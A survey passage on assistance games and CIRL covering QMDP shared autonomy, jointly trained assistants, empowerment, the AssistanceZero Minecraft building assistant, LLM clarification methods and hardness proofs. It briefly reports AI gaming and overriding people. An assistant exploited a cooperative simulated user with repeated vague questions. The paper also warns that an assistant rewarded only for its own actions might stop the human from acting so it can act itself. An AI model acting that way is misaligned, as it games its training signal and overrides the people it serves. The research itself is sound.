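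In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues still used a fixed human model, but they trained it to imitate people instead of writing its rule by hand. They also replaced the exact solver with a neural network that guides a search.

### Assuming that the uncertainty ends after one step

A robot can avoid most of the work of a POMDP by assuming that it will know θ from the next step onwards. It first works out, for each θ separately, what every action would be worth if it knew that θ. It then averages these values under its current belief:

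Q(s, b, aᴿ) = Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, aᴿ).

Here Q_θ(s, aᴿ) is the value of taking action aᴿ now and acting optimally for θ afterwards. Computing Q_θ means solving an MDP, so the planner solves one easy problem for each value of θ and never plans over beliefs. Researchers call this method QMDP or hindsight optimisation.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used QMDP for a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. They minimised cost instead of maximising reward. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) derives the formula by swapping the order of minimising and averaging. The true problem is to find the policy with the lowest average cost over the possible goals. QMDP finds the lowest cost for each goal and then takes the average, as if the robot could pick a different policy for each goal. The result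 is never higher than the true cost, so the estimate is either exact or too optimistic.

The method works well when one action helps with several goals. Suppose a cup is three units to the left of the robot's hand and four ahead, and a block is three to the right and four ahead, so each is five units away. Moving one unit straight ahead brings the hand about 0.76 closer to both objects. Moving one unit directly towards the cup brings it 1 closer to the cup but only 0.18 closer to the block. If the person is equally likely to want either object, that is an average gain of 0.59, so the robot moves straight ahead. If the robot is 90% sure that the person wants the cup, moving towards the cup gains 0.92 on average and is the better choice.

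The same assumption keeps the robot from giving up reward to get information. Suppose the pie crust is ready, Alice is home, and ten time steps remain. The right filling earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and either finishes the pie. Each of the three fillings is equally likely to be the right one. Asking Alice reduces the reward by 0.05, waiting reduces it by 0.01, and she says nothing unless asked. The table compares QMDP's estimate of each action's value at the first step with its true value if the robot acts optimally afterwards.

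| Action | QMDP estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Put in apple now | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ask | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wait | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robot waits, because it expects to know the filling at the next step anyway. At the next step it still doesn't know, so it repeats the calculation and waits again. After nine waits it has to guess, and it earns 0.33 − 0.09 = 0.24 on average instead of 0.95.

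Changing the numbers would not help much. Asking and waiting both leave the kitchen as it was, so the QMDP formula gives them the same later value, and only their immediate rewards differ. If waiting has the higher immediate reward, the robot will never ask, however useful the answer would be. It will still make the crust while Alice is away, because the crust is a step toward all three pies.

Javdani and colleagues knew that their robot would never try to gather information and argued that this suited their task. The user supplies information constantly through the joysticks, so the robot learns without asking, and they expected frequent questions to annoy her. In the experiments, they also simplified the calculation of Q_θ by assuming that the user would stop steering and the robot would finish alone. They therefore used the human model only to infer which object she wanted, not to plan.

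That inference uses the same maximum-entropy assumption as the 2016 grid experiment, but it counts only her joystick inputs, not the arm's movements. Otherwise, a robot that moved towards the cup would treat its own movement as evidence that she wanted the cup.

The three possible goals in their test were a canteen, a block and a cup on a table. Each object could have many suitable grasps, and a ball in one of their examples had 16. The robot needed to list these grasps but did not have to guess which one the user preferred, because the value of a goal is the value of its best grasp. The arm moved through continuous space rather than on a grid.

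Ten people with experience in robotics picked up each object with this system and with an older one, which predicted the most likely goal and helped only when it was confident. The new system was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less input (p = 0.021). But users leaned toward the older system, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferred the older system) to 7 (preferred the new one), though this preference was not statistically significant. One said of the new system, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own".

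The experiment compared two practical systems, so it can't show how close QMDP came to the optimal POMDP policy. It revealed a weakness in the human model, though. Javdani and colleagues assumed that users steer as if there were no assistance, but some of those who liked the system let the arm do most of the task and only corrected its choice of object. They were adapting to the robot, as the human in a CIRL game does. Javdani and colleagues hoped to extend their model to a two-player game. Later planners, such as the one in *AssistanceZero*, search over several future steps without assuming that the uncertainty is about to end. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games in which a planner loses nothing by making that assumption.

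### Training both players together

Reinforcement learning can keep both players in the game without planning for them explicitly. Two programs play the game many times, and each adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the shared reward. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained an assistant this way with a second program standing in for the human, then replaced that program with real people.

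In most of their games, ten objects of two kinds lay on a 5 × 5 grid, and only the principal received information about which kind to collect. Each player could move in four directions or stay put, and a game lasted ten steps. The players could communicate only by moving. The team scored 1 for each object of the right kind it collected and −1 for each of the wrong kind. Each player was a recurrent neural network that estimated the value of its actions from its observations so far.

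Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs and tested each on 100 new layouts. The table gives the average reward when the principal could move without penalty and when each of its moves carried a penalty of 0.4.

| Team | Free moves | Costly moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant also knows the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Trained principal and assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Assistant has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
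| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The pair came close to the score of a team with nothing to infer. When moving carried a penalty, the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. The principal moved just enough to show which kind it wanted, and in some games the assistant learned this from the principal staying still. The human who waits to ask for a sandwich uses the same kind of signal.

The assistants also learned to seek information. In one experiment, the players could see only neighbouring cells, and the assistant stayed beside the principal until a move revealed the target. In another, with a single object in a small L-shaped space, the assistant moved into the principal's view as a way of asking about the object, and the principal stepped closer if it was worth collecting. A QMDP robot would not take such a detour just to get an answer.

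Joint training gives up the guarantee of an optimal pair. It also takes a lot of training. The grid experiments used 15 million games (150,000 updates of 100 games each) to train a pair in which the assistant had to distinguish between two kinds of object. In a version where the players saw images of the grid, most training runs became unstable. Woodward and colleagues changed the network design to reduce the problem, but 64% of runs still failed.

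They used this last version in a test with ten people, each of whom played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. The people averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while the assistant and its training partner averaged 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. Without those games, the teams of a person and an assistant averaged 4.7, about the same as the trained pairs, but this comparison somewhat favours the teams with people because it excludes failures only from their results. Woodward and colleagues concluded that the assistants could coordinate with people but sometimes misread what they wanted.

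The misreadings are a version of the coordination problem that arises through training. In one experiment, both players always moved in the same direction at the start, but the direction differed between training runs. Such a habit works only with a partner who shares it. Shah explained on TalkRL why training does not correct this. In a competitive game, a program that plays against itself is penalized for its weaknesses and learns to remove them. In a cooperative game, two copies that coordinate perfectly already earn the maximum reward, so nothing in training pushes them to learn to work with an unfamiliar partner.

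Woodward and colleagues suggested training each assistant with a population of partners. Laidlaw and colleagues later objected that human models produced by reinforcement learning or planning can differ a lot from real people, and used human data instead. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the players learn together.

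### Using words as well as actions

The cooks in the kitchen game are not allowed to talk, but a real person can usually say something about what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, inferred a person's goal from her actions and her words together. Inverse planning means working out what a person would do if she had each possible goal, and then using Bayes' rule to find which goals best explain what she did. If w is what she says, and her words and her action are independent once θ is known, the new belief is

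b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(aᴴ given s, θ) · P(w given s, θ).

Suppose the human in the two-step kitchen follows the fixed rule from the first section and adds bread, which raises the robot's belief in a sandwich from 1/2 to 2/3. She then asks for the tomatoes. If 40% of people who want soup would say this, but only 2% of people who want a sandwich, the belief in soup becomes

(1/3 × 0.4) / (1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.02) = 0.91.

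One vague request outweighed the misleading action. If she had said "pass me that", which is equally likely with either recipe, the belief would have stayed at 2/3 for a sandwich.

Language gives the robot more information per step, so it may need fewer steps to identify the goal, but it does not reduce the work of evaluating each goal. For every candidate goal, the robot needs a plan and a probability for each sentence, and a language model can supply only the probabilities. The human model must now predict how people speak as well as how they act, so it can be wrong in more ways. The planner still doesn't choose the human's policy, so the robot interprets her signals without working out which signals would be best for the team.

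Laidlaw and colleagues count this work among the small-scale games. Their 2025 system handles more goals, but it does not replace the use of language because it learns from a player's actions in a building game, not from what she says.

### Raising a person's influence instead of guessing her goal

A robot might help a person without knowing her goal by giving her more control over what happens. Researchers measure this control by empowerment, the most information that her choice of actions can carry about the resulting state. If actions have deterministic effects, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach.

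Du, Tiomkin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person in a room with four doors. Door A is too small for her, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. With every door shut she can only stay where she is, so she has one outcome, or 0 bits. Opening B gives her two outcomes, or 1 bit, and opening C as well gives her three, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A or D too would add no new outcomes. The robot therefore opens B and C, whatever her goal is. A robot that tried to infer her goal might wrongly conclude that she wants to go through B, and leave C shut.

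In *AvE* (2020), they added this measure to an ordinary reward,

R = R_original + c_emp · ℰ_human(s_h),

where s_h is the human's state, ℰ_human is her empowerment, and c_emp sets how much it counts. R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions. The robot learns to maximise the total by reinforcement learning. There is no θ in the formula, so there are no decision rules, no belief over goals and no cost that grows with |Θ|.

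Du and colleagues wanted to avoid inference because it can fail if people don't behave as the human model predicts. But without inference, the robot ignores evidence about the person's goal. If it had time to open only one door, B and C would each be worth 1 bit, so it would have no reason to prefer C even if she were already walking towards it.

In the two-step kitchen, empowerment gives the robot no guidance. Whatever is in the pot, the human can add bread, meat or tomatoes, or wait, and each choice leaves the pot with different contents. Her empowerment over one step is therefore always 2 bits. Empowerment counts a ruined sandwich the same as a finished one, so the robot might as well add ingredients at random.

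Empowerment can be computed exactly only in simple worlds with a small table of states, so *AvE* approximates it elsewhere. A NeurIPS reviewer's summary of *AvE* (2020) describes the approximation as the variance of possible outcomes over a given horizon. The tests covered a small gridworld and a simulated lunar lander, and included a user study.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) criticises earlier empowerment methods for modelling influence over only one time step. If a person stands two steps from a door and the robot opens it, this doesn't change where she can be after one step, so a strict one-step measure gives the robot no credit. The 2024 method estimates influence over several steps with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise which outcomes belong with which actions. Like the earlier methods, it doesn't infer what the person wants.

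### How small the tests were

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues judged that earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters, meaning values of θ. Elsewhere in the paper, they say earlier work had fewer than 20 goals. The table lists the sizes of the tests, Shah's example, and two sets of CIRL games from the previous section.

| Work | Possible goals | Task |
|---|---|---|
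| Javdani and colleagues | 3 objects | Real robot arm, continuous movement, until the hand closes |
| Fisac and colleagues | Up to 4 recipes | Kitchen with 18 states of the food |
| Malik and colleagues | Up to 6 recipes | Kitchen with two ingredients and three actions per player, solved exactly |
| Woodward and colleagues | 2 kinds of object | 5 × 5 grid, five actions per player, ten steps |
| Shah's pie example | 3 fillings | Illustration, with no experiment |
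| *AvE* | None represented | Gridworld and lunar lander |

The judgement holds for every row that has a set of goals, but not for all the earlier literature. The 2016 grid experiment had up to ten continuous weights and therefore infinitely many values of θ, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided solving the full game. Fern and colleagues' folder program treated every folder on a user's computer as a possible goal, which would normally mean more than ten. Laidlaw and colleagues also describe the earlier settings as small two-dimensional grids, which does not fit the robot arm.

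We can't infer how many goals a method could handle from the small number used in a test. QMDP solves one problem per goal, so going from 3 objects to 300 would multiply that work by 100, which might well have been feasible, but the table in front of the robot had room for only a few objects. With ten features at three levels each, QMDP would have to solve 59,049 problems, and with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals it could not even list them. Woodward and colleagues ran into a different problem at a much smaller scale. Most of their image-based training runs collapsed when the assistant had only two kinds of fruit to tell apart.

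## Search with neural networks on a building game

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, combines tree search with a neural network that predicts the human's goal and her next action. With the human model held fixed, the remaining problem is a POMDP, and the algorithm looks for the robot's best response rather than an optimal policy pair.

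### A house that only one player can see

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. At every time step, the human and the assistant can each wait, move one cell in any of six directions, place a block or break one. A player who places a block also chooses the cell and the type, so there are over 20,000 possible actions. Most are invalid at any given moment, because players can only reach nearby cells and cannot break air. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps. Both players have unlimited blocks, which makes the assistant's job harder because it cannot help just by fetching materials.

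The reward parameter θ is the complete plan of a house. The human sees it as a transparent blueprint laid over the world. The assistant sees the blocks, the players and who last changed each cell, and the two cannot talk. The plans come from CraftAssist, a collection of Minecraft houses built by people who were asked to make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down some of the larger houses to fit 9 × 8 × 8 cells and kept separate sets for training and testing. The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ is the number of possible goals, but the game draws its goals from this much smaller collection.

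Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the world s into the house θ. The reward for a step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s′ is the next state. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its text gives +1 for a correct action.) The team therefore earns 1 whenever either player places or breaks a block correctly, and loses 1 for every mistake. Some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the house, whereas the final decorations require a lot.

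### Why plain reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. It is model-free, meaning that it does not plan ahead by predicting what will happen. The assistant played with a model that imitated people.

PPO had trouble because the reward was noisy. Much of it depended on what the human did, and even a sensible guess about the house was sometimes wrong. Placing a block that is right with probability p gives an average immediate reward of 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, and the assistant trained with PPO soon learned to build little or nothing.

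The table shows averages over 1,000 episodes with houses the assistants had not seen in training. Each of the three modified versions of PPO keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
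| Reward only for the assistant's own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions changes the game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from doing something in order to do it itself. They also trained the PPO network to predict the house. Adding this to the best version lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%, so learning to predict the goal was not enough without a way to plan with the predictions.

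### Searching without knowing the goal

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero combines Monte Carlo tree search, of which POMCP is a variant, with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates how good each position is. The search requires the position and reward that result from each move, but in the building game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a house that the assistant cannot see.

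AssistanceZero's network fills both gaps with two additional outputs. All four take the history of states and actions as input.

| Output | What it predicts | What it learns from | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probability of each assistant action | How often the search tried each action | 1 |
| Value | Discounted future reward | The reward that the team went on to earn | 0.01 |
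| Goal | Type of block in each cell of the house | The actual house | 3 |
| Human action | The human's next action | The action that she took | 1 |

Each simulation starts from the current history h and picks the assistant action aᴿ with the highest

Q(h, aᴿ) + c · π(aᴿ given h) · √(Σ_b N(h, b)) / (1 + N(h, aᴿ)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the action, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and N is the number of those simulations. The policy output supplies π, and c is 1. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried. After 25 simulations, an action with π = 0.5 that the search has tried nine times gets a bonus of 0.5 × 5/10 = 0.25, while an untried action with π = 0.1 gets 0.1 × 5/1 = 0.5.

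The program then draws a human action from the network's prediction, computes the next state and adds the average reward under the predicted goal. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. It then uses the value output to estimate future reward and updates the averages along the path. During training, it runs 100 such simulations before each real action and chooses an action with probability proportional to N^1.5. If 60 simulations tried one action and 40 tried another, it takes the first about 65% of the time.

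Because the list of actions is long, the search first picks the kind of action and then, if necessary, the cell and block. POMCP simulates with a known model and draws a possible hidden state for each simulation, whereas AssistanceZero learns its model and averages the reward over all goals.

### A belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Averaging over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals sounds impossible, but here the sum is short. A placed or broken block changes one cell, and whether that was right depends only on what the house has in that cell. So for an action a that changes cell c,

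Σ_θ p(θ given h) R(s, a; θ) = Σ_k p_c(k given h) r(a, k),

where k runs over the ten types of block, p_c(k given h) is the predicted probability that the house has type k in cell c, and r(a, k) is +1 or −1. The goal output therefore needs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers. If an empty cell has a 70% chance of being oak, a 20% chance of being air and a 10% chance of being glass, placing oak there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

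This calculation remains exact if the cells are linked. Suppose that four cells form a wall that is either all oak or all stone, with equal probability. Oak is right in each cell half of the time, so an oak wall earns 0 on average, just as it would if the cells were independent. The links would matter if the team earned 1 for getting the whole wall right and nothing otherwise. An oak wall would then succeed with probability 1/2, but multiplying the four separate probabilities gives 1/16. The kitchen game has the same all-or-nothing reward, so separate probabilities for each part of the recipe would not be enough there.

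The assistant also needs the links between cells in order to learn from what the human does. Once she has placed one oak block in the wall, the other three cells should be oak too. A belief made of a separate distribution for each cell cannot store this connection, but the network stores it in its weights. It recomputes all the probabilities from the whole history at every step, so it can raise the probability of oak in all four cells at once. This replaces Bayes' rule with a learned approximation that is not guaranteed to match the true belief.

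The network makes new predictions at every simulated step, so the search can account for what the human's later actions would reveal. To estimate the reward from the human's action, the program uses the goal prediction made after that action. If the human breaks a block, the block probably didn't belong there, and a prediction made beforehand wouldn't reflect this. For the assistant's action, the program uses the earlier prediction, which gives the same average with less noise.

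### Training and computing power

The simulator contains the house for every training game, so the network can be trained on the right answer for its goal output. In each of 500 rounds, the program plays 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, stores them in a buffer and updates the network on 65,536 stored steps. The 500 rounds total about 8.2 million steps of play, or about 5,500 full-length episodes, and require about 820 million search simulations. The final PPO assistant trained on about 4.9 million steps.

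The goal output tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the network close to the predictions it made when it first played each step. In a separate comparison, removing the penalty lowered the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to 18.1%, although the two error ranges overlap. Removing the network's memory lowered the share to −0.6%, slightly worse than contributing nothing.

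Laidlaw and colleagues wrote their own simulator, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. They don't report the total training time. For evaluation, they used 20 simulations per action, roughly the number an NVIDIA GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card can run in real time. The trained assistant did just as well without any search during play. The search is therefore useful mainly for training the policy output, and most of the computation takes place before the assistant is used with people. The instructions for the released code, in PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, suggest a single simulation on a computer without a graphics card, in which case the assistant acts directly on the policy output.

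### Choosing the human model

The assistant still needs a human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses over 18 episodes. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half with an experienced player who could not see the plan. The last three used piKL, a tree search for rewarding actions that starts from the imitation model's suggestions.

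The table lists the two reward-based models and the imitation and piKL models that used all 18 episodes. Cross-entropy here measures how badly a model predicts what people do when they build alone, so lower is better.

| Model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
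| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the paper uses natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.98 means the model typically assigned a probability of about 14% to the action the person took. For the PPO model, the figure is about one in 200,000. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The piKL model predicted almost as well and built at nearly the same pace as people.

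Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all of them. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. This is evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational, as most of the kitchen experiments do.

### Comparison with imitation

Many AI assistants start from a network that imitates human data. To build a similar assistant for the game, Laidlaw and colleagues generated 10,000 episodes with the imitation-based human model, hid the houses and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. Like a code-completion tool, the resulting assistant acts when it is confident about what the human will do next. They then made a second version by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the network to copy the experienced player who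 had helped in half of the recordings. They tested both with the piKL human model.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human about a quarter of her work, while the assistants trained by imitation saved her almost none. But the comparison favours AssistanceZero in two ways. It was tested with the same human model it had trained with, and the SFT assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to copy, though Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for it. They did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step for chatbots, which would require people to judge single actions.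 More than half of an assistant's actions are usually just movements.

### The study with people

Sixteen people tested the assistants. Each person built one house from the test set five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who could not see the plan. Nobody told them what kind of assistant they had.

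Participants rated the SFT assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 ± 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 ± 0.4 and the human player's at 4.0 ± 0.5 (90% confidence intervals). They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too tall, and after the human broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

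The study's 16 participants are too few for a precise estimate of how much work the assistant saves. But the study does show that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated human can help real people build unfamiliar houses, which the cross-tests between human models could not show. The policies that Woodward and colleagues had trained together sometimes failed with real people.

### What was solved

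AssistanceZero computes an approximate best response to one fixed human model. The piKL human model chooses actions as if the assistant would do nothing, so it does not plan to teach the assistant. It may have picked up some teaching habits from the recordings, but training does not search for better ones. In the two-step kitchen, this would be like training a robot for a human who never discovers that waiting can mean "sandwich".

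The paper's definition of the game also restricts the human by letting her action depend only on the world state and θ. The paper cites the 2016 CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but the 2016 result also lets her action depend on the robot's belief, which can help her communicate her goal. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, and at each of two steps the human sends one of two signals that leave the world unchanged. If her choice depends only on the state and the goal, she sends the same signal twice, and the robot can at best narrow the goals down to two. She could use the second signal to separate the remaining pair if she took the robot's belief into account. In practice, the imitation models had a memory and did not obey the restriction.

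Nobody can compute the best response for this game, let alone the optimal policy pair, so nobody knows how close AssistanceZero came to either. The experienced player's higher rating suggests that AssistanceZero could have done better.

### Is CIRL still confined to toy domains?

Laidlaw and colleagues present their results as evidence that complex assistance games can be tractably solved. The size of the game supports this claim, since it has a three-dimensional world, thousands of actions, long episodes and goals that people designed for themselves. The assistant also handled houses it had never seen and helped people it had never worked with.

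The problem may be easier than the number of goals suggests, because the reward splits into separate cells and the houses share regularities that a network can learn. Training also requires a fast simulator and a supply of known goals. Most importantly, the method avoids the joint planning problem that made CIRL games take so much computation to solve. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that AssistanceZero and the 2018 algorithms perform well in experiments, but that designing learning algorithms that provably play such games optimally remains an open problem.

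The result shows that a huge parameter set doesn't by itself keep assistance games small. When the reward has the right structure, a network can represent the belief compactly, and the remaining POMDP can yield a useful assistant. But the result doesn't reduce the computation needed to find an optimal pair of policies. A game whose reward depends on how all the parts of a goal fit together would be a harder test of the same method.

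### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the approach might train language-model assistants. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human with the task in mind, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the code must pass. An assistant trained this way would have an incentive to ask questions and little incentive to fool the user, because the judge would score its work against the real task.

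Several later projects train language models in a similar way, but without AssistanceZero's search. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulated user knows an intent taken from a real conversation, and the assistant sees only the messages. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used generated intents to train a small assistant over several turns of conversation. Results were better when the reward came from the simulated user than from a separate judge.

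An assistant can also learn bad habits from a fixed simulated user. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an assistant learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add. This worked because the cooperative simulator revealed more of its hidden goal after each vague question, but it did not carry over to more complex cases that called for precise questions.

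Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the assistance-game model to conversation in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They state that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals expressed in natural language. A written request has no fixed grid of cells whose probabilities a network could predict. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose a few possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how well it could act afterwards. It asks the question only if that value, minus a penalty for the question and answer, exceeds the value of acting at once. In the pie example, it would ask about the filling.

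Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0% of preferences for new users and 58.8% for users among those examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Treating each preference separately in the belief helped substantially, and AssistanceZero uses the same kind of simplification for cells. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and they have not yet tested it with real users.

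AssistanceZero's goal output is trained on the true goals, which are rarely available outside a simulator. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by training a small model to propose several goals with probabilities and rewarding it when those goals make the person's observed actions likely. The trained model produces its guesses in a single pass, fast enough to help people in real time. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, without inferring goals. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

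Laidlaw and colleagues released their code, the house data and a trained assistant, so others can rerun the experiments. The company Gensyn used the same design to build a public Minecraft assistant that trains on recordings of its users. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* reports no measurements of how much the assistant helps. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the original results.

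## Proofs of a hard core and of an easy class

The experiments described so far show what particular algorithms can do, but not whether a better one could find optimal policy pairs quickly. Two preprints from July 2026 address this question. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that even a one-round game is hard to solve exactly or to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of games in which a short calculation finds an optimal pair, however long the game lasts.

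### One round as a covering problem

In the one-round game, the human sees a randomly drawn θ and acts. The robot sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. A human policy assigns an action to each value of θ, and a robot policy assigns a response to each human action.

Suppose there are six equally likely goals, numbered 1 to 6, and the robot has three actions. Action A satisfies goals 1, 2, 3 and 4, action B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and action C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. The human can only raise her left or right hand, and neither gesture affects the reward. The team earns 1 if the robot's action satisfies her goal and 0 otherwise.

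With two signals, the robot can use at most two of its actions. If it responds to the left hand with A and to the right hand with B, the team succeeds with goals 1 to 5 and earns 5/6 on average. If it responds with B and C instead, the team always succeeds, because she can raise her left hand for goals 1, 2 and 5 and her right hand for 3, 4 and 6. Finding the best policy pair therefore means finding the two sets that together cover the most goals.

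This is a small case of the maximum coverage problem, where the task is to pick k sets from a collection so that they cover as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any such problem into a one-round game by making each element a goal, each set a robot action, and k the number of human signals. Any choice of k sets gives a policy pair that succeeds with every goal those sets cover. Conversely, any deterministic robot policy uses at most k sets, and no human policy can make it succeed with a goal outside them. Random policies do not help, because a computer can quickly replace a random robot policy with a deterministic one that earns at least as much reward with the same human policy.

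Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) of the maximum coverage. It is therefore also NP-hard to guarantee such a fraction of the maximum reward in one-round games, even if every reward is 0 or 1 and the human's actions serve only as signals. The 2016 game has simultaneous moves, so the same exchange takes two steps there, one for the signal and one for the response.

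A greedy planner, which always adds the set that covers the most new goals, shows where the fraction comes from. In the example, it first picks A, which covers four goals, and then B or C, which adds only one. It covers five of the six goals because the optimal solution leaves out A, the best single set.

But greedy choice can't do much worse than this when signals are free. Adding the k optimal sets would close the gap between the greedy planner's coverage and the optimum, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it or more. Each greedy choice therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the remaining gap, and k choices leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap. This bound is 1/4 for two signals and about 0.35 for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as k grows. Feige's result means that no fast method can guarantee a better fraction for every k, unless P equals NP.

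### What remains after the 2018 update

The example has 2⁶ = 64 human policies and 3² = 9 robot policies, which makes 576 pairs. With the update by Malik and colleagues, a planner needs only 6 × 2 = 12 comparisons for each robot policy, or 108 for all nine, instead of a search through the 64 human policies.

In general, however, there are

|Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ|

robot policies, because the robot needs a response to every human action. With 20 signals and 100 robot actions, that is 10⁴⁰ policies, although a table of rewards for 1,000 goals would have only two million entries. The hardness proof therefore doesn't contradict the 2018 result. The saving removed the factor that grows exponentially with the number of goals, while the factor that grows exponentially with the number of human actions remained.

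The same exponent appears in the number of conditional plans, which is why extra ingredients added so much computation in the kitchen experiments. Some of that computation may be due to value iteration, but if P differs from NP, every exact method needs more than polynomial time on some one-round games.

The hard single-round cases need many human actions, though, not just many goals. If the human and the robot each have four actions, there are only 256 robot policies to try in a single round, however many goals there are. For any fixed number of human actions, trying every robot policy takes polynomial time.

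### Older results on teams

Researchers had known for decades that one-round team problems could be hard, but in their proofs each player knew something the other did not. *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1982) considers two agents who each make a private observation and must reach compatible decisions without communicating. A computer can quickly work out whether suitable decision rules exist if each agent has two options, but the problem is NP-complete if one agent has two options and the other has three.

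Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, showed that finding the rules with the lowest average cost is NP-hard even if each agent has two options and every cost is 0 or 1. They also found an easy case, in which one agent knows the other's observation and a computer can decide in polynomial time whether the two can always reach compatible decisions.

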